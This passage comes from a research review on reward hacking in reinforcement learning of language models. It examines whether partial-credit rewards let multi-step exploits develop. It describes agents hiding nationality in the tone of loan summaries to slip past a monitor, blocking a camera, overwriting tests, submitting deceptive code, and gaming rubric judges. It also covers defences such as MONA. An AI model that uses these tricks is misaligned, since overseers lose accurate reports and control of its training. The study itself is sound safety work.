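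This exploit has two parts, since one step has to encode the nationality and the other has to decode it. To find out how the parts developed, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had no training on the task, and let it make the decisions. They then calculated how much of the agent's reward depended on the agent deciding for itself:

(agent's reward − frozen model's reward) ÷ agent's reward

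Early in ordinary training, the frozen model earned almost as much as the agent from the same summaries. A gloomy summary makes even an untrained reader more likely to reject the loan, so this first version of the exploit worked without a trained second step. Later in training, the frozen model earned only about half as much as the agent. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agent had developed a code that it could read better than the frozen model.

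This is the closest observed case of a simple exploit growing into a coordinated one. The slanted summary fits the stepping-stone pattern because it earned reward by itself and gave the second step a signal that it could learn to read more accurately.

The share also reached about 50% in agents that did not use nationality, because they had learned to make better decisions from neutral summaries. Some of the increase under ordinary training may therefore reflect better decisions in general. The researchers also did not test whether the private code would have developed if the slanted summary had been blocked.

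This case fits poorly with the claim about graded rewards, because the exploit grew in stages under a binary decision reward. Random guessing gets half of the decisions right, so the model had plenty of successes to learn from at the start. If a slightly slanted summary raises the share of correct decisions from 70% to 75%, the average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and each further percentage point adds 0.02. Averaged over many rollouts, the binary reward increases with small improvements in the code, just as a graded reward would.

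The monitor's penalty, the only intermediate reward signal in this environment, seems to have mattered little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid the nationality in the tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, and that this reluctance influenced what it tried.

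Rewarding agents for the first step of an exploit doesn't guarantee that they will learn the second. In an environment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Both could earn more by taking turns to win at very low prices. They tried several ways of coordinating, and their rewards jumped when they did, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers attribute this to the training setup, in which both agents were changing at once and episodes were much longer.

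### An exploit with an unpaid setup step

Camera Dropbox is a 4-by-4 grid with a hole in one corner, two boxes, and a camera pointed at the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects this. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. It earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves.

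Blocking the camera earns no reward in itself, and the extra moves slightly reduce the agent's score. An honest solution that takes 5 moves earns 0.95, while an exploit that takes 15 earns 1.85. An agent that blocks the camera but gets only one box into the hole earns 0.5, less than an honest agent, because the episode then continues to the 50-move limit. The partial credit for each box is not a stepping stone to blocking the camera, because the first box earns the same reward whether or not the camera can see it.

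In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found the agent's policy by value iteration. This method starts with a complete description of the environment and works backwards to calculate the best total reward still available from every position, so it doesn't need to discover moves by trying them. It finds the exploit if it looks far enough ahead for the reward from the second box to outweigh what the agent loses by blocking the camera.

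The researchers also lengthened the exploit by using four partly transparent boxes, of which the agent needed one, two or three to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it had to plan before the exploit became worthwhile. This result doesn't show how long a learner would take to find the three-box version by chance, which is where partial credit might help.

For the original two-box environment, the researchers also trained a small neural network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which does have to explore. The network also learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates from the released data, in which the trained agent used the exploit 91.5% of the time and the intended solution 7.7% of the time.

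An agent can therefore learn a setup step that earns no partial credit, at least in a very small world. The board had 16 squares, and the runs lasted about a million moves, or at least 20,000 attempts. PPO also has a value network, which can learn that a blocked camera is valuable, while basic GRPO has no such network. A language model also has far more possible actions to search through.

This environment also shows why partial-credit and binary rewards are hard to compare fairly. If the designers switched to a binary reward that gave 1 for getting at least one box into the hole, the second box would add no reward and the exploit would disappear. Any difference in the agent's behavior would come from removing the reward for the exploit, so it would not show how partial credit affects the agent's search for the exploit.

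### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

In all three environments, a reward that arrived late in the rollout made an earlier step worth taking. Farquhar and colleagues designed their training method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), to break this connection. It trains each step only on that step's own reward:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

An overseer gives the approval by judging how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. This gives the agent a reason to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. To train a neural network this way, the researchers split each rollout into single steps and treat each one as a complete attempt.

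When an agent unlocks a test file and then overwrites the expected answers, ordinary training reinforces both actions, because the reward at the end counts for the whole rollout. With MONA, unlocking the file earns only its immediate reward, which is zero, plus the overseer's rating of that action. The later reward does not reinforce the unlocking, whether it is 0.5 for passing half of the tests or 1 for passing them all.

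Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. A MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. An agent in ordinary training has an incentive to influence later states and rewards too.

MONA should also prevent a setup step from spreading merely because it occurs in successful rollouts. Test overwriting spread this way in Wong and colleagues' screening experiment, but MONA would not have helped there because the overwriting and the correct solution were in the same response.

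In the two language-model environments, the researchers gave the MONA agents and the ordinary agents the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also counted toward the first. In test-driven development, the MONA agents earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on the held-out tests. In the loan environment, they scored about as well as possible without using nationality. In Camera Dropbox, where MONA also used approval calculated from the intended solution, Heath reports rates of 0.0% for the exploit and 99.9% for the intended solution.

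To test whether MONA works only by keeping agents from discovering exploits, Farquhar and colleagues started training in Camera Dropbox from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained the exploit away, and the agent learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch.

But MONA doesn't protect against a setup step that earns an immediate reward. In the earlier example of ten tests split between two unprotected files, if the environment runs the tests after every action and rewards each improvement, each overwritten file earns 0.5 immediately. Unless the overseer's disapproval outweighs these rewards, MONA reinforces both edits, and the multi-step exploit can develop as two single-step ones. Farquhar and colleagues mention this possibility, though they consider it unlikely that agents would often come across long exploits by accident in this way.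 It may be more likely in environments that give partial credit after each action.

The exploit can also return if the approval is based on actual outcomes. In one experiment on loan applications, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with an outcome-based reward. A frozen model read the agent's summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to slant its summaries, and nationality again influenced the decisions.

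This happened because the simulated decision let the later reward influence the first step. The frozen model could respond to a gloomy tone without any training, so the approval rewarded the same simple exploit that had appeared early in ordinary training. One of the paper's theorems similarly implies that if the approval equals the future reward expected under the best policy, MONA learns that policy, even when it is an exploit.

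In Camera Dropbox, the researchers avoided this problem by calculating the approval from a policy that pushes only one box into the hole. Developers usually don't have a perfect example of the intended behavior, so Heath tried classifiers trained to recognize intended and exploitative behavior. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it solved the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes is unlikely to have learned the exploit either, so the result is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe.

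Agents trained with MONA also miss good plans that the overseer can't recognize as good. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider it more practical to detect exploits and fix the reward.

### Easier exploits as preparation for harder ones

In an earlier study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested how exploits escalate from one task to the next. They trained language models on a sequence of tasks that the models could game, from easier exploits to harder ones, starting with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They then tested whether the models would go on to *reward tampering*, in which a model changes the code that calculates its own reward.

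Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, put the rate of tampering below 1% and note that standard countermeasures did not eliminate it. They rate the overall evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible", their term for positive findings from studies with significant limitations. The limitations in this case were the low rates and artificial conditions.

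Each stepping stone in this experiment was a whole task. A model that flatters a user has completed the exploit for that task and received its reward, so it doesn't need partial credit. The experiment is therefore evidence for the other route described earlier, in which a habit learned on easier tasks carries over to harder ones, even under binary rewards.

Later studies found more carry-over between tasks, though not in every case. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a model that learned harmful behavior while giving advice also lied consistently in a separate booking task. The behavior carried over less in other models, and general benchmark scores hardly changed.

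*Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes two studies from 2025. Taylor and colleagues found that models trained on many low-stakes hacks also hacked in new settings and sometimes did unrelated harmful things. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to hack coding environments later showed sabotage-like behavior in some evaluations, and that certain countermeasures reduced this behavior.

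Reinforcement learning in general also seems to make hacking more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of open models and finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased the hacking rate by 32% to 170%. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of its runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models had the same pretraining, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. Neither comparison separates the effects of graded and binary rewards.

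### Long exploits within a single attempt

Recent agents can put together a long exploit in a single attempt, whereas the search calculation assumes that training has to assemble one over many rollouts. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 large software projects, such as writing a C compiler, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. Of 1,300 rollouts, 179 (13.8%) contained at least one move toward an exploit, and 132 (10.2%) submitted work designed to get around the tests. None of these earned reward. Several attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more.

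Once an agent had a plan, each step made the next more likely, and nearly three-quarters of the rollouts that moved toward an exploit ended with one in the submitted work. If 35 steps were instead independent, each with a one-half chance, the full sequence would appear about once in 34 billion rollouts.

This resembles the earlier theoretical case of a model that always finishes the exploits it begins, where partial credit adds little. However, some of the 179 rollouts only probed the tests, and none of the 132 submitted exploits worked, so a reward would have had no successful exploit to reinforce. The agents were also finished products, and it is unknown how much their earlier training had taught them about exploits.

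Many agents turned to an exploit when honest work looked too hard. One decided after about 25 steps that the project was infeasible, and another gave up on part of its compiler at about step 513. A third worked mostly honestly for around 1,500 steps before it tried to pass the tests by deception. The exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens (units of text) as honest attempts at the same task.

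*Reward Hacking Benchmark* contains a more controlled test of this explanation. Its harder tasks require more honest work but offer the same opportunities to cheat. All 13 models tested used exploits more often on the harder versions. The rate for OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. This fits the training experiments in which models hacked less when they could solve more problems honestly.

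The same benchmark links tasks into chains, where each task depends on the results of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, became somewhat more common up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The jump may have more to do with the fifth task than with the length of the chain, because that task is the first whose result the agent can't check, as the grader uses hidden data. The sample was also small, with five chains of each length per model.

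The most common exploit in the benchmark was to skip required work, for example by inventing an intermediate result. A developer who gives partial credit for intermediate results without checking how the agent obtained them would reward this exploit.

Agents can also discover an exploit gradually without any change to the model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of the earlier games and a way to find the hidden answer. The three models that cheated often needed several games to discover how. After cheating once, they almost always cheated again. The models learned from their recent experience, so training did not have to reward the first attempt.

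Every exploit in *SWE-Marathon* failed because the grading was careful. Before release, the developers found and closed 12 exploits. They also added checks that set the score to zero when they detect cheating, though exploits that left no trace could have gone unnoticed. The official score is pass or fail, but Desai and colleagues also calculated partial scores, mostly from the fraction of tests passed, to compare failed attempts. A rollout that the checks had caught could still get a high partial score. Training on these partial scores could therefore reinforce exploits that the official score rejects.

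### Choosing programs by their visible pass rate

A pass rate can also favor an exploit when it is used to select programs rather than to train a model. In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), *SpecBench*, coding agents built 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while held-out tests required the same features to work together. The researchers measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates.

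The agents passed almost all the visible tests, but the gap grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. For the largest gaps, the researchers report a similar trend of 27 points, but program size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Deliberate exploits were rare and did not cause most of these gaps. Agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a task needed several at once. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The trend with program size therefore mainly shows that visible tests measure quality less accurately as programs grow, and it is weak evidence that exploits grow with task length.

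More complete visible tests helped in some cases. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

More searching didn't reliably help either. In an earlier version of the study, agents repeatedly rewrote code for graphics processors to make it faster. After 10 steps, the code had become faster in the visible test but not in realistic use on 26.4% of tasks. After 100 steps, the share was 57.8%. The researchers suggest that the search found most of the real improvements early and then increasingly selected exploits. Because each new program could build on an earlier one with a high score, this is similar to a graded reward reinforcing an exploit in stages. But the researchers didn't trace individual exploits from one program to the next,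 so some may have appeared all at once.

The clearest example of a graded score leading a search to select an exploit comes from the C compiler task. During one search, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another version stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. It passed 97% of those and none of the held-out tests, and the search selected it. A binary score would have given both programs zero, since neither passed every visible test, but it also would not have ranked the genuine compiler above an empty file.

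## Evidence from rubrics and step-by-step grading

A rubric reward adds up the criteria that a judge marks as met, much as a pass rate adds up the tests passed. A rubric for a single medical question can have 30 criteria, and an answer can meet any one of them without meeting the others. If partial credit lets a model learn an exploit one part at a time, this should be easy to observe with rubric rewards.

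### Points that an answer can earn one at a time

The usual rubric reward is the weighted sum described earlier, the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a weighted sum as the basic form. Even *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves out criteria at random to reduce hacking, uses one. Gunjal and colleagues advise designers to write each criterion so that a judge can assess it on its own. This simplifies grading, but it also lets an answer earn each point separately.

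Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever, and the rubric has five criteria:

| The answer… | Weight | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| tells the parent to have the baby examined urgently | 3 | 0.3 |
| lists three warning signs | 2 | 0.2 |
| explains how to take the baby's temperature | 2 | 0.2 |
| gives advice on feeding and fluids | 2 | 0.2 |
| uses plain language | 1 | 0.1 |

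An answer that contains only plain-language advice to have the baby examined at once scores 0.4. An answer that covers everything except the urgent examination scores 0.7, although it omits what the parent most needs to know. Advice on feeding adds 0.2 to any answer, even if the rest is wrong. False statements don't lower the score, because no criterion covers them.

A model could learn to meet the five criteria in any of 120 orders, and its score would rise at every step. If all the answers in a group score the same except one that also earns the points for feeding advice, GRPO reinforces that answer as strongly as it would a lone complete success. It did the same with the first step of the four-step exploit. If the reward were 1 for meeting all five criteria and 0 otherwise, only the last criterion in each order would raise the reward.

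### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A model can earn undeserved rubric points because the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, with 16 responses per question. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but their grades did not affect the reward.

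Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three frontier models rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The judge's most common mistake, in 33% of 53,447 cases, was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Each criterion is scored as all or nothing, but a lenient judge gives full credit for partial work. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, and the weaker judge simply made more of them. The mix might have shifted if simple exploits had been growing into more elaborate ones, but the categories describe the judge's mistakes and could miss a change in the model's methods.

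To isolate gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the stronger judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Because the same judges gave both results, weak judging can't be the main explanation.

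On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. These changes match how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria for required content made up 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content only 8.6%. During training, the share of required-content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

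The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a model can attach to almost any medical answer. Answers satisfied 26% of these criteria at first and 60% later. These criteria carried 8.4% of the weight but accounted for more than a fifth of the total increase in the score. Criteria that required a specific fact carried about half of the weight, and the share satisfied rose only from 21% to 34%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer answers contained more false claims mainly because they contained more claims overall.

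The researchers ran each configuration only once and did not retrain with a more balanced rubric, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline. The medical runs do show roughly how much each cause contributed. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one, so the stronger judge prevented more than half of the decline. The rest came from gaps in the rubric and the stronger judge's remaining errors.

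### What changes when criteria must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the problem to adding up the criteria scores. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations. They measured *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble those used in training. They also measured *appropriateness*, the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient and states it clearly.

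Averaged over three runs, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria, one of which is that the answer should not bury the emergency referral in a long text.

The study also measured what individual changes were worth before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale where full marks are 100:

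| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups that must hold together |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Add an unnecessary, risky medical test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 |

With the weighted sum, naming one item raises the score far more than deleting the key advice lowers it. This is unusually direct evidence that a small part of an exploit can raise the score by itself.

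The grouped reward in the last column gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it is met. In the example of the baby with a fever, suppose that the criteria for temperature advice, feeding advice and plain language form one group with half of the total weight. If the model meets each of the other two criteria 30% of the time, independently, always including the feeding advice adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 to the average reward, compared with 0.2 under the sum. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the feeding advice adds 0.405. Grouping therefore gives almost no reward for meeting a criterion until the model can also meet the rest of the group, much as a binary reward did for an agent that made its own tests trivial.

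Before training, the paper's remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups, rewrite each group as a paragraph and add a condition that makes the group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group, but points from one group can still make up for failure in another. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric combined 32 criteria into four groups. The group on recognizing an emergency has 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails it can still earn about 75% of the reward.

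The researchers compared several ways of combining the criteria:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
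| ProRubric with everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it (27.1), and giving the critical criteria more weight didn't help either (25.3). The sum therefore caused part of the decline.

The better rewards don't score each small criterion separately and add up the results, but several of them still give partial credit, so partial credit in general was not the problem. ProRubric did about as well when it gave partial credit within groups, and the overall score from 1 to 10 is also a graded reward. The version with everything in one group is the closest to a binary reward. It beat the weighted sum by 10.9 points, and several graded rewards beat it by a margin within a point of that. In about two-thirds of the one-group version's training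 groups, all the responses had the same reward, which may explain its lower coverage.

Every trained version in the table also remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness, so preventing separate points did not stop the decline. The measured size of the decline also depends on the judge. These figures come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians almost as well as the average physician does. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the decline was 8.2 points instead of 28.1.

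With the weighted sum, scores on a separate test of appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not explain the improvement in writing. In science, answers earned nothing for merely naming an item, but they still earned credit for relevant material that nobody had asked for.

### Steps that the model can split or merge

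Some rewards grade the steps of a solution instead of a list of criteria. Shan and Shao note that this assumes the work divides into meaningful steps. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found that a model can exploit this assumption if it chooses where its steps begin and end.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems. A grading model marked each step as correct or incorrect and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards was

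reward = 0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. A wrong solution with four correct steps and one incorrect step earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the model splits the four correct steps into 19 trivial ones, the reward rises to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. Each additional split adds a little by itself. When every solution in a group fails, these small differences are all that GRPO has to compare, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them.

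The number of steps and the reward rose together throughout training. On one problem, the model used 19 steps after 80 updates and 39 steps after 270, spreading simple arithmetic over several steps. Both solutions reached the right answer. If the grader marked every step correct, the extra steps earned no reward on this problem, and the model had learned to add them from other problems where they did. Of the four rewards compared, this one led to the lowest test accuracy.

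Another reward had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step 1/*K* and each incorrect step −1/*K*, where *K* is the number of steps in that solution, then normalized these rewards by subtracting the mean across all steps in the group and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one with ten steps that earn 0.1 each and one with a single step that earns 1. After normalization, the single step gets +3.16 and each of the ten gets −0.32. The algorithm then adds up these values from each step to the end of its solution, so the first step of the ten-step solution gets −3.16, even though every step is correct. This part of the reward made up only 20% of the final advantage, but the model still learned to put the whole solution into one step.

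Splitting and merging can both develop gradually, because each small change moves the reward in the same direction. But the most damaging exploit appeared when Rahman and colleagues used only the final verdict, a binary reward. The model got the assigned problem wrong and then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. The grader approved the appended solution, so the reward reached 1 while test accuracy fell to almost zero.

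With graders that checked each step before giving a verdict, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates. With a grader that gave only a verdict, training went smoothly for about 400 updates and then suddenly collapsed. One would expect a sudden collapse if a binary reward began to reinforce a rare exploit, but the paper doesn't report how often the exploit appeared before the collapse. Requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it stopped the exploit.

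### Looking for a setup step

The exploits of weighted sums and step counts partly fit the stepping-stone account, since the model collects reward piece by piece. But most of the pieces don't depend on one another. For example, a disclaimer still earns points without the list of symptoms, and it makes the list easier to write only if the model develops a general habit of adding material. Each answer is also a single response, so it counts as one step under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, however many points it earns.

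One finding in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer. By the end of training, the models had completed groups of criteria more often when the groups started one criterion short than when they started further from completion. This happened with both the weighted sum and ProRubric. Starting close to completion may have helped the models finish those groups, but the groups may also have been easier from the start. The criteria also describe useful content, so completing a group isn't necessarily an exploit.

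A multi-step exploit of a rubric would need an early action that changes how the judge grades a later one. Suppose an agent handles a refund over several turns, and the rubric asks whether it checked the customer's identity before paying. In its second turn, the agent falsely writes in the case notes that it has made the check, and in its fifth turn, it pays. If the judge accepts the notes as evidence, the payment earns credit it would not have earned without the false note. This setup step is unrewarded if no criterion covers record-keeping, but it becomes a stepping stone if keeping notes earns its own point.

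*CM2* (2026) uses checklists to train agents that call tools over several turns. Some items count only after the agent has satisfied others, which prevents it from earning later points in isolation. This rule would also make the false note more valuable, because the note would unlock every item that depends on the identity check.

The closest candidate among actual training runs is in *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where the model writes its own rubric and then an answer. Half of the reward depends on whether the answer meets the model's own criteria, 30% on a ready-made rubric and 20% on the format. To keep the model from writing a few trivial criteria and then satisfying them, the researchers made a format reward that is highest for ten criteria and falls to zero for five or fifteen. Ten trivial criteria would still earn the full format reward. As with self-written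 tests, each trivial criterion that replaces a hard one raises the expected score, so partial credit could lead the model to this exploit gradually.

Yu and colleagues do not report that this happened, but one of their results could be an early sign of it. They measured the quality of the model's rubrics by how accurately another model judged answers with them. Training without the ready-made rubric lowered this accuracy from 71.7% to 68.1%, while training with only the ready-made rubric raised it to 74.6%. But the model trained on its own rubrics improved on instruction-following tests, from an average of 53.2 to 57.2, so it was still learning the task. The model also writes the rubric and the answer in a single response, so even ten trivial criteria would not make a multi-step exploit.

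A model can also influence the judge directly. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge sometimes rewarded answers for simply claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. When such answers were regraded with an instruction not to give credit for these claims alone, the rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this kind of self-certification among biases that training can exploit. The claim affects how the judge grades the rest of the answer, but it earns reward within the same response, without any later action.

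Conversations offer more room for a real setup step. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports training a model over whole conversations with a simulated user, using a learned preference score instead of a rubric. The reward kept rising while a separate measure of quality first improved and then declined. The model learned to ask several questions at once and to offer the user ready-made options. Such questions could steer the user's reply and raise the score of a later turn. But the same habits appeared when the model trained on single replies, so they can earn reward even when there is no later turn to influence.

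None of these studies documents an early turn that changes how a judge grades a later one. Researchers could look for such a case by replacing the early turn with a neutral version, keeping the later turn word for word, and grading the later turn again, much as Farquhar and colleagues switched the nationality in loan applications. If the later turn scored lower, the original early turn had raised its score. The researchers would also need to check that the early turn had earned some reward by itself, because otherwise partial credit can't explain how the model learned it.

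## Trials of reward designs that limit payment for partial exploits

A developer can keep partial credit but change the reward for each partial success, or reward only full success and penalize obvious mistakes along the way. Researchers have tried several such designs, mostly on programming tasks. Nearly all of them measured how many problems the trained model solved rather than how often it cheated, so the effect on exploits is mostly inferred from how much each design rewards a partial step.

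### Squaring the share of tests passed

With ten tests, a linear reward pays the same for every additional test. Squaring the share of tests passed moves most of the payment to the later ones:

| Tests passed | Linear reward rises by | Squared reward rises by | Binary reward rises by |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| From 4 to 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| From 9 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1 |

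In the exploit with two unprotected files of five tests each, the first edit earns 0.5 under the linear reward, 0.25 under the squared reward and nothing under the binary reward. Squaring halves the reward for the first edit, but that edit still raises the score by itself. Squaring also increases the reward for the second edit from 0.5 to 0.75.

Under GRPO, squaring may not weaken the first edit at all. If one rollout in a group of eight edits a file and the other seven score 0, its advantage is 2.65 under both graded rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Squaring changes the advantages only when the group contains at least three different scores. Suppose one rollout edits both files, three edit one file, and four pass no tests:

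| Rollout | Advantage, linear | Advantage, squared | Advantage, binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both files edited | +1.98 | +2.46 | +2.65 |
| One file edited | +0.54 | +0.10 | −0.38 |
| No tests passed | −0.90 | −0.69 | −0.38 |

Here squaring almost stops the reinforcement of half-finished exploits, but it increases the reinforcement of the finished one. If the rollout with full marks were an honest solution, the numbers would be the same and squaring would help the designer. Squaring gives little protection on very hard tasks, where no rollout has yet done better than the partial exploit.

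In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the three rewards while training a small model, Qwen3-4B-2507, to write and revise competition programs. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt on two versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

| Reward | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.65 | 55.21 |
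| Binary | 64.22 | 55.36 |
| Linear | 68.23 | 59.86 |
| Squared | 70.40 | 61.57 |

Partial credit helped far more here than in the experiments of Li and colleagues, possibly because a group of eight is more likely to contain no success than a group of 16. Fu, Zhang and colleagues say the squared reward did better partly because it discouraged models from gaming the early tests. But they counted only correct programs, and squaring could also have helped by favoring honest programs that were nearly complete.

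Both of their graded rewards count only the tests a program passes before its first failure. This rule may limit exploits more than squaring does. If an honest program fails a test in the first file, overwriting the second file earns nothing, so the agent has to make the edits in order. In the earlier five-file example, a fixed order roughly doubled the length of the search, but it was still far shorter than under a binary reward.

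The training data also made it easy to cheat. Nearly a quarter of the prompts contained a failed program, the input and expected answer of a test it had failed, and an instruction not to hard-code that answer. If that test was the first one the program failed, the model could raise its reward by adding a special case for that input, which would move the first failure further down the list. The paper does not report how often the model did this.

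### Giving harder tests more weight

The VeRPO scheme of Wang, Wu and colleagues addresses a different weakness of pass rates. As a model improves, more of the tests become easy enough that it passes them in almost every attempt. These tests come to dominate the total, and a program that passes only them can outscore one that handles the few difficult cases.

VeRPO gives each test a weight of exp(−2ρ), where ρ is the share of the group's attempts that pass it. It then divides this weight by roughly the number of tests with a similar ρ, so that a crowd of easy tests can't add up to a large reward. Suppose 90% of attempts pass each of eight easy tests and 10% pass each of two hard ones. The shares of the available credit are then:

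| Program passes | Pass rate | Difficulty weights only | VeRPO weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight easy tests | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| The two hard tests | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

Each test's weight depends on how often attempts pass it, so a cheat that works only on simple inputs gets much less credit. The weights don't account for how an attempt passes, however, so an agent that overwrites the expected answers to the two hard tests gets 83% of the credit instead of 20%.

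VeRPO's weights also change as an exploit spreads. In the earlier example of two files with five tests each, suppose every rollout edits the first file and one in ten also edits the second. The tests in the first file then count as easy, so the second edit earns about 86% of the available credit, compared with half under a pass-rate reward. VeRPO thus gives less credit for a step the model has mastered and more for the next one, which helps the model learn a staged exploit just as it helps honest learning.

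When the model revises its program over several turns, VeRPO credits each turn only for the tests the program passes in that turn. As with MONA, an early setup step gets none of the partial credit later turns earn. It still receives credit from VeRPO's separate reward for full success.

Without the reward for full success, the weighting beat the binary reward on all five reported coding scores, by 0.6 to 6.0 points. Raw pass rates beat the binary reward on three scores and lost on two, although the paper's text describes them as worse. When combined with the reward for full success, difficulty weights without the correction for similar tests did worse than raw pass rates on all five scores. Correcting for the number of easy tests therefore seems to matter more than rewarding difficulty, but none of these scores measures cheating.

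### Paying for programs that run

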